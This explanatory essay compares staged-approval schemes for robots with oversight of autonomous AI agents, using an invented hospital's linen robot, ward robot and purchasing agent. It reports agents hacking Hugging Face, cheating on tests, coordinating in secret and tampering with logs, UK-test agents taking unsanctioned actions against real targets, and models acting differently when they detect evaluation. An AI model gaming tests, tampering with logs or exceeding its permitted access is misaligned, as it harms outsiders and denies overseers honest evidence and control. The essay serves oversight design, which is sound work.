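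If the laboratory sets the gate at 300 operations without a failure, passing it rules out only failure rates above about 1 per cent, by the rule of three. At a 1 per cent failure rate, a laboratory that runs 50 operations a day would have a failure every two days on average. A system that fails once in 200 operations has a 22 per cent chance of passing the gate, and would then run for about four days on average before its first failure. To rule out failure rates above one in 10,000, the laboratory would need 30,000 operations without a failure, which would take 600 days.

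Automatic demotion makes the gate more reasonable than it looks from these numbers, because the system loses its new autonomy after its first incident. A laboratory can accept this if the worst likely incident is a spilled sample, but demotion comes too late if the first incident could be an explosion.

The 300 operations may also include few dangerous ones. If 270 of them move harmless liquids and 30 heat reactive chemicals, the bound for heating is about 10 per cent. Heating should have its own count, starting with quantities too small to injure anyone even if the reaction ran out of control.

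A separate safety program can hide the planner's mistakes, just as a safety driver can. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, the AI plans to add a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicts that the temperature will jump to 300 degrees Celsius, so the safety program rejects the plan, and the AI revises it to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. A planner could propose something dangerous 20 times and still finish with 300 successful operations, so the laboratory should count the rejected plans too. It should also find out whether the simulation would catch a mistake involving a chemical it models badly.

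It is also not always obvious whether an operation succeeded. *Safe-SDL* cites a case in which a synthesis produced both the intended substance and an unwanted one of the same mass. The first instrument couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued and ended up with a complex mixture. A laboratory that relied on that instrument would have counted a failed operation among its 300 successes.

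For some experiments, moving from level 2 to level 3 hardly affects safety. Flash heating, for example, can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for a person watching to intervene. The laboratory has to limit the energy available and build equipment that contains a failure, however good the AI's record is.

### How the schemes compare with robot permits

An agent's permission usually lists tools, data and actions, while a robot's lists places and speeds. The more important difference is who decides. Public authorities issue the three robot permits in the table below, but several of the agent schemes leave the decision to the organisation that builds or uses the system. This may be reasonable for an assistant that sorts a company's own files. When mistakes would mostly hurt outsiders, as with prescriptions, someone outside the company should be able to stop the system, as Utah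 can.

| Scheme | Scope | Evidence for more freedom | Who decides | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's pilot | Renewals of listed drugs | Reviews of 250 patients, then 1,000; no pass marks | State office, with the licensing division | The state can end it at any time |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Limited internal access | The company's own judgement, with monitoring of action sequences | OpenAI | OpenAI |
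| *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (proposal) | Defined clinical tasks | "Convincing" evidence of safe behaviour | Not specified | Not specified |
| Cuneo and colleagues (proposal) | Listed actions, accounts, data and tools | Tests of the complete system, legal permission, accepted risk | The organisation using the agent | The same organisation |
| Autonomy certificates (proposal) | One agent design in one environment | Outside evaluation | A third-party body | New assessment after a change |
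| Doctor-style licence (idea) | Medical practice | Evaluated training, then a monitored residency | Federal agency and state | State licensing division |
| *Safe-SDL* (proposal) | Experiments within set limits | Hundreds of operations without an incident | The laboratory | Automatic after an incident |
| California's driverless taxis | Approved roads, speeds, hours and conditions | 50,000 miles with a driver and 50,000 without, plus a safety case | Department of Motor Vehicles; Utilities Commission for fares | The department can restrict, suspend or revoke |
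| Zoox's demonstration rides | Listed vehicles and areas | A month of driving data and a meeting; no required score | Federal road safety agency | The agency can revoke |
| San Mateo County's robots | One robot at one location | Safety plans, logs and audits; no later stage | The county | The county can refuse the yearly renewal |

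## Whether staged approval works for AI systems that act alone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to give AI more autonomy only gradually. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a system must perform reliably in low-stakes settings long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never reach a more important job.

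This reasoning rests on six premises:

1. Somebody can state the system's scope and enforce it.
2. The system stays the same between stages.
3. People notice its failures.
4. Its conduct at one stage predicts its conduct at the next.
5. Early failures are small and reversible.
6. Whoever gave permission can withdraw it in time.

Suppose the invented hospital now has three systems. The linen robot does a single job. A ward robot, run by a general AI model, follows spoken instructions. A purchasing agent, which is only software, checks stock, emails suppliers and pays invoices without anyone watching.

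### Can anyone enforce the scope?

Walls, locked doors and a speed limiter limit where the linen robot can go and how fast it can move, whatever its software does. They limit the ward robot in the same way, but they can't stop it from handing over the wrong tablet.

Nothing restricts the purchasing agent except limits that someone builds in software. The hospital can list the agent's tools, but a web browser and an email account are enough to do much of an office worker's job. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents on five levels by how much of the program the AI model controls. Below the top level, the developer decides which functions exist, and the model at most chooses which to use, when and how. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might do.

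In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, about 1,200 agents used the board, although each was in a separate sandbox (a closed-off computing environment).

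Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests. It ran cyber security tasks 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

The two cases show different weaknesses. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that the British institute's agents did not break out of their sandboxes. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters, so it was relying on the agents to stay within the limits of the task. At OpenAI, the separate sandboxes did not keep the agents apart.

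The tests show that telling an agent where to stop is a weak way of enforcing its scope. But the institute's figures are not a sound basis for predicting how a purchasing agent would behave, because these were hacking tests, and an agent told to buy linen has no reason to attack anyone. The models also differed greatly, with 17 of the 19 actions coming from one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", a principle from computer security that gives a system access only to what its job requires. The hospital's bank could refuse any payment above $500 or to an account that isn't on a list, and its mail server could deliver the agent's messages only to known suppliers. These limits would hold even if the agent misunderstood or ignored its instructions. Given the Hugging Face attack, the hospital should also have somebody try to get past the limits before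 the agent starts work, because the agent's approval depends on the limits as much as on the agent itself.

### Does the system stay the same?

The hospital can freeze the linen robot's software and know roughly what it has approved. Freezing the ward robot's software is harder if its AI model runs on another company's computers, because that company might replace the model overnight without the hospital knowing. Liu points out that a model or cloud provider may control what a robot can do, while the effects on safety and jobs occur at the site where it works.

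The purchasing agent's behaviour can change without any update. It may keep notes from earlier orders, and a new supplier's catalogue contains text that no tester has seen. If the hospital connects the agent to the payroll system, the same model can also do a different kind of damage.

If every such change cancelled the earlier evidence, no agent would finish a stage. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes reassessing only what a change affects, as Cuneo and colleagues do. A new supplier might require repeating a few tests, while a new model or access to payroll would require a much fuller evaluation.

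Software has an advantage here because developers can repeat tests quickly. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 recorded orders and each takes the agent three minutes. A hundred copies could work through them in five hours. A delivery robot that makes 40 trips a day would need 250 days to make 10,000 trips. An agent's developer therefore has little excuse for releasing a new version based on the old one's record. But these tests are useful only if the agent handles a recorded order as it would a real one.

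### Would anyone notice a failure?

Somebody usually hears when the linen robot hits a trolley, but the ward robot can fail while appearing to succeed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls this an unsafe success and recommends counting it separately from a task completed safely. If a patient asks for water and the robot pushes past someone on crutches to bring it, the hospital's log may show only a completed delivery. The robot may also show warning signs before it hurts anyone, such as repeated attempts to grip a cup or growing delays while it replans.

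The purchasing agent's failures can be even harder to notice. If it mistakenly sends a supplier a patient list, the original stays in place, so nothing looks wrong.

People may also miss a failure because an agent has interfered with the evidence. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

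In principle, software is easier to watch than a robot. A computer can record every file an agent opens and every message it sends, whereas a hospital relies on witnesses to report that a robot blocked a doorway. The hospital can keep the agent's log on a machine that the agent can't write to, and use another AI model to search it for suspicious sequences of actions. This makes the premise more plausible for agents than for robots, provided somebody acts on what the log contains.

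A log alone doesn't show why something happened. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of serious misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, whether a particular part of their training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fix would address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

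Staged approval needs those answers. Waymo's repeated recalls over motorway closures showed that a fault can remain after a company notices it and installs a fix. The developer of an AI agent could make the same mistake by restoring the agent's access after correcting only the visible symptom.

### Does good conduct on probation predict anything?

Staged approval mostly works for the linen robot, as long as the corridor, the loads and the software stay similar. An attendant may hide the robot's mistakes by moving obstacles, but the robot cannot behave better in response to the attendant's presence.

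The purchasing agent might be able to tell a test from real use, as many AI models can. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families studied, the newest model scored highest.

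A set of questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. All the judges also tended to find sessions by Anthropic's Claude models more like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems, but their scores still measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it considers unprompted that it might be in a test, or changes its behaviour as a result.

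Some models bring up testing without being asked. Li and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Because such remarks can become much more common as a model is trained, a developer can't measure them once and assume they will stay rare. The increase doesn't show that the model behaved worse when it thought nobody was testing it.

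A model's silence about being tested is also inconclusive, because the model may carry a signal that it is in a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models whose inner workings are open to researchers. Using that activity alone, a simple statistical tool could separate test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 for every model.

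#### What recognition does to the evidence

Suppose the hospital is 80 per cent confident that its purchasing agent is trustworthy. Otherwise, it is an agent that would misuse its access on 1 per cent of tasks, but never on a task it recognises as supervised. Let f be that 1 per cent, r the share of supervised tasks it recognises, and n the number of supervised tasks. The chance that the bad agent finishes with a clean record is:

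(1 − f × (1 − r))ⁿ

After 300 clean tasks, the hospital can work out how likely it is that it has the bad agent.

| Supervised tasks that the bad agent recognises | Its chance of 300 clean tasks | Probability that the hospital has the bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 90% | 74% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 20% |

Probation is less informative when an AI system can recognise that it is being supervised. If the bad agent never recognises supervision, 300 clean tasks reduce the hospital's doubt from 20 to 1 per cent. The same reduction takes 3,000 clean tasks if the agent recognises supervision 90 per cent of the time, and clean tasks don't reduce the doubt at all if it always does.

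The calculation applies only to behavior that depends on being watched. If the agent confuses boxes of 10 with boxes of 100, it will presumably do so under supervision too, so the 300 tasks are as informative as they would be for a robot. Many of the failures a hospital worries about are like this.

#### Do models act on it?

The evidence is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments on whether models would act covertly. Explicit reasoning about being evaluated could reduce covert actions, and removing it could increase them. Some of the good behaviour in those experiments seems to have depended on the model believing it was being tested.

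Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which the compliance rates of only five of 25 models differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether the models thought they were being observed. It cites another in which stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models. Only one of the 15 correlations between its measures was statistically significant, so a model that is good at spotting tests does not necessarily change its behaviour much when it spots one.

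This is the best reply to the objection. Recognising a test does not make a model deceptive, and an approver who assumed it did would reject nearly every model. But the reply depends on measurements of particular models, most of which are already being replaced, so the hospital would need evidence about its own agent.

Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave badly in a test because it has concluded that the simulation has no consequences. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, it is uncertain how far the model in the British tests recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought they were part of the exercise, the episode is evidence less of malice than of the danger of an agent that can't tell a test from the real world.

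The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar in most of the safety data, except in a test of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The similar rates suggest that the other tests were fairly realistic, though the developer acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without ever mentioning it.

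A hospital can partly avoid the problem by checking real work. If it reviews a random 5 per cent of the agent's orders after they have gone out, and the agent can't find out which ones, the agent has no separate probation to recognise. The checks have to continue after promotion, because stopping them would show the agent that probation had ended.

Even with this, the hospital can't know how the agent would use a power it has never had. An agent may handle 10,000 small orders honestly because none of them gave it much to gain. If the hospital then lets it sign million-dollar contracts, the record of small orders is evidence of its arithmetic and punctuality, but not of how it would act with much more to gain. The same doubt applies to the ward robot, which might learn from its cameras whether an attendant is nearby and behave differently when alone. The studies described here tested models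 on text, not on robots, so they don't show that robots already behave this way.

### Are early mistakes small, and can anyone undo them?

The linen robot's first mistakes are likely to be small because its weight and speed limit how hard it can hit someone. The ward robot can do greater harm through what it carries or says, and if a patient swallows the wrong tablet, restarting the robot won't undo the effects.

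The purchasing agent's early mistakes can be large. On its first day, with permission only to read one database, it could leak 40,000 patient records in a single email, and nobody can recall them once a stranger has copied them. Mitchell and colleagues add that actions which look safe individually may cause harm together, so limiting each action doesn't always limit the total damage.

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for staged approval because it happened during an evaluation, before any customer had used the agents for the task. Testing comes before the first stage so that mistakes stay inside the laboratory. In the British case, the attempts against real people and organisations failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm, but it had not planned for those people to be part of its test.

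Narayanan and Kapoor suggest designing systems so that people can reverse the systems' actions. The hospital could hold each payment for a day, keep deleted files for a month, and choose suppliers that accept returns. The agent's mistakes would then do little harm, like those the linen robot makes in its corridor. This works well for purchases and files, but it can't work for a leaked secret or a drug that a patient has taken.

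The hospital could require a person to approve every action instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this removes much of the benefit of automation. They expect that the person would then approve requests without checking them, or that a less safe competitor would win. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals would take nearly 17 hours a day. If only the 40 actions that are irreversible or expensive need approval, the work takes 20 minutes, and the person might read each request. Each request should also show where any attached file came from, so that the person can catch a leak spread over several steps.

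### Can permission be withdrawn in time?

An attendant can stop the linen robot with a button, but the ward robot may have to set down a tray or steady a patient before stopping. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that people react too slowly to prevent many collisions and losses of balance. The robot needs automatic protection against those. A person is better placed to decide what the robot should do next, or whether it should go back to work.

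Stopping the purchasing agent takes even less effort, because the hospital can cancel its passwords without any risk of a load falling on someone. But the agent may already have done a great deal by then. The British institute contained its incident within roughly an hour of discovering it, which is fast by most organisations' standards. However, the unsanctioned activity had taken place between 25 and 28 July, so the delay before discovery may have mattered more than the time taken to contain it.

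Software can also take more actions in an hour than a robot can. A delivery robot whose trips take 20 minutes makes three trips in an hour. If 1,200 software agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 432,000 actions in an hour.

Cancelling an agent's access doesn't remove what it has left behind. According to Scientific American, the agents in the British tests left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. The hospital would therefore have to look for forwarded emails, new accounts and copied files before it declared the incident over.

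Automatic limits can help when an AI system acts faster than people can respond. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a preset threshold. Stock markets introduced such curbs after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading probably played a part. The hospital could suspend its agent after ten payments in a minute or the first message to an unknown address. This would stop a fast mistake without waiting for someone to notice it, but a patient thief could stay below the thresholds, so the hospital would still need audits.

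The agent must not be able to control the switch that sets its limits. Mitchell and colleagues fear that a system free to write and run any code might override human control. A hospital can reduce this risk by having its bank and mail provider enforce the limits on their own computers, where the agent isn't permitted to run code.

### A robot has one body, but an agent has many copies

Several of these differences come from the body. A robot is slow, it is in one place, and an inspector can count it.

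| | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Somebody has to buy, install and maintain each one | A developer can start thousands of copies in minutes |
| Place | A building or street that an inspector can visit | Wherever its accounts and network connection reach |
| Speed | One physical job at a time | Many actions a minute, in several places at once |
| Repeating tests | Often months of physical work | Often hours |
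| Records | Sensor data and whatever people report | A log of nearly everything, if the agent can't alter it |
| Stopping | May have to reach a safe position first | Immediate, but copies and earlier actions may remain |

Liu expects robots to spread more slowly than the progress of their AI models would suggest, because each site needs money, safety certification, maintenance and changes to how people work. This gives regulators extra time without any action on their part. Narayanan and Kapoor observe a similar delay with driverless cars, which took more than two decades to improve through experience on the road because safety limited how much driving developers could add at each step.

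The ward robot's body limits it to one patient at a time, but the company that supplies its AI model can change the behaviour of every ward robot in the country overnight. So even if the robots are scarce and easy to count, their behaviour can change as quickly as a software agent's.

Limiting the number of agents works badly. San Mateo County can issue a permit for each robot because a shop that wants a second one needs space for it. A permit for each agent would mean little when a single job can start 1,200 copies in the morning and delete them by evening. The hospital should instead limit how much all the copies together may spend in a day, how many patients' records they may open, and how many outsiders they may contact.

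Copies also complicate the evidence. If 1,200 copies of an agent each complete one order from the same supplier, they have repeated nearly the same test 1,200 times, like a thousand cars tested on one sunny day. Unlike cars, agents may also message each other and join in the same misconduct.

### Three views on how far to go

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather regulate how people use AI than restrict its development, and they want that regulation to be sector by sector. They argue that banks, hospitals and roads already have regulators, and that the threat of losing a licence has helped restrain driverless car companies. Waymo succeeded where Cruise and Uber failed, and they believe this was partly because of its strong safety reputation.

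This suits the linen robot and probably the purchasing agent, since a hospital knows what its orders should look like. But it doesn't cover the period before a system has its first customer. For example, no hospital or banking regulator was overseeing the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that markets protect people poorly when harm is hard to trace to a product, as with social media. A leaked record may be nearly as hard to trace, so a company selling a bad agent could keep its customers for much longer than a taxi company whose cars hit people.

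The paperclip argument fails for a system that appears well behaved until it gains power, because that system would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on with better detection, access to the model's internals, and several layers of defence. They may be right, but then the safety of the later stages depends on those defences rather than on a good record in the early ones.

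Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed how agents could help or harm values such as privacy, security and efficiency, and concluded that the risk to people rises as users give up control. They accept that agents that leave people some control can be useful. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

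Their case is strongest for actions like launching a missile, where one mistake is intolerable and no number of years without an incident would justify removing the human. It is weaker as a rule about agents that write code. An agent that writes a program to sort photographs on a computer without a network connection could do little harm, while a less autonomous one that can order drugs from a fixed menu could kill someone. Whether an agent can act "beyond predefined constraints" matters more than who writes the code. They also identify possible risks and benefits without measuring how often either occurs, so they can't show that full autonomy is worse in every use.

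A third approach requires a safety case before each increase in autonomy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the developer state which version of the system the case covers, what the system may do, with which tools and under whose authority, and how much risk is acceptable. The developer should then list the evidence, the assumptions, and the changes that would require a new review. This approach is more flexible than a ban and more demanding than requiring a certain number of hours without incident.

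However, a safety case for an agent relies heavily on tests, so it has the same problem with evaluation awareness as a probation period. The developer still has to write down assumptions such as "The agent can't distinguish our audits from ordinary orders," which an outside expert can then try to disprove. If the developer merely reports 300 successful tasks, nobody may think to ask whether the agent could tell which ones were audits.

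### What to keep and what to replace

Starting with a narrow job and changing one thing at a time still make sense for an agent. Fixed periods of supervision and limits on the number of machines are less suited to agents.

| Feature of staging for robots | For an agent |
|---|---|
| A narrow first scope | Keep, with limits that outside systems enforce |
| A set number of supervised hours | Replace with tests for competence and random audits of real work that never stop |
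| A cap on the number of machines | Replace with caps on the total money, records and contacts for all copies |
| New evidence after a software change | Keep, and repeat the tests each time |
| Less supervision after a good record | Keep for cheap, reversible actions; require approval for each of the others |
| A stop button | Keep, and add automatic limits and a search for what the agent left behind |
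| A final stage with no supervision | Replace with a permanent cap |

A permanent cap is a limit on autonomy that stays in place however good the system's record is. Some robot schemes already have one. Eide and Holt would never let a robot physically assist a person without live supervision. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, even the highest level allows an AI system to act directly only in defined uses, with continued supervision. Under a cap, a hospital will keep paying people to check some decisions that the AI system would have got right. Caps are worth that expense where a single mistake would be disastrous and good conduct on smaller tasks is weak evidence of how the system would handle the larger one.

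For the purchasing agent, the hospital could begin by approving every order. After several hundred good orders, it could let the agent reorder linen and gloves from existing suppliers for up to $500 at a time and $5,000 a day, and review a random sample each week. If those reviews went well, it could later raise the limits. A person would still approve every new bank account and every message containing patient data, however long the agent had gone without a mistake.
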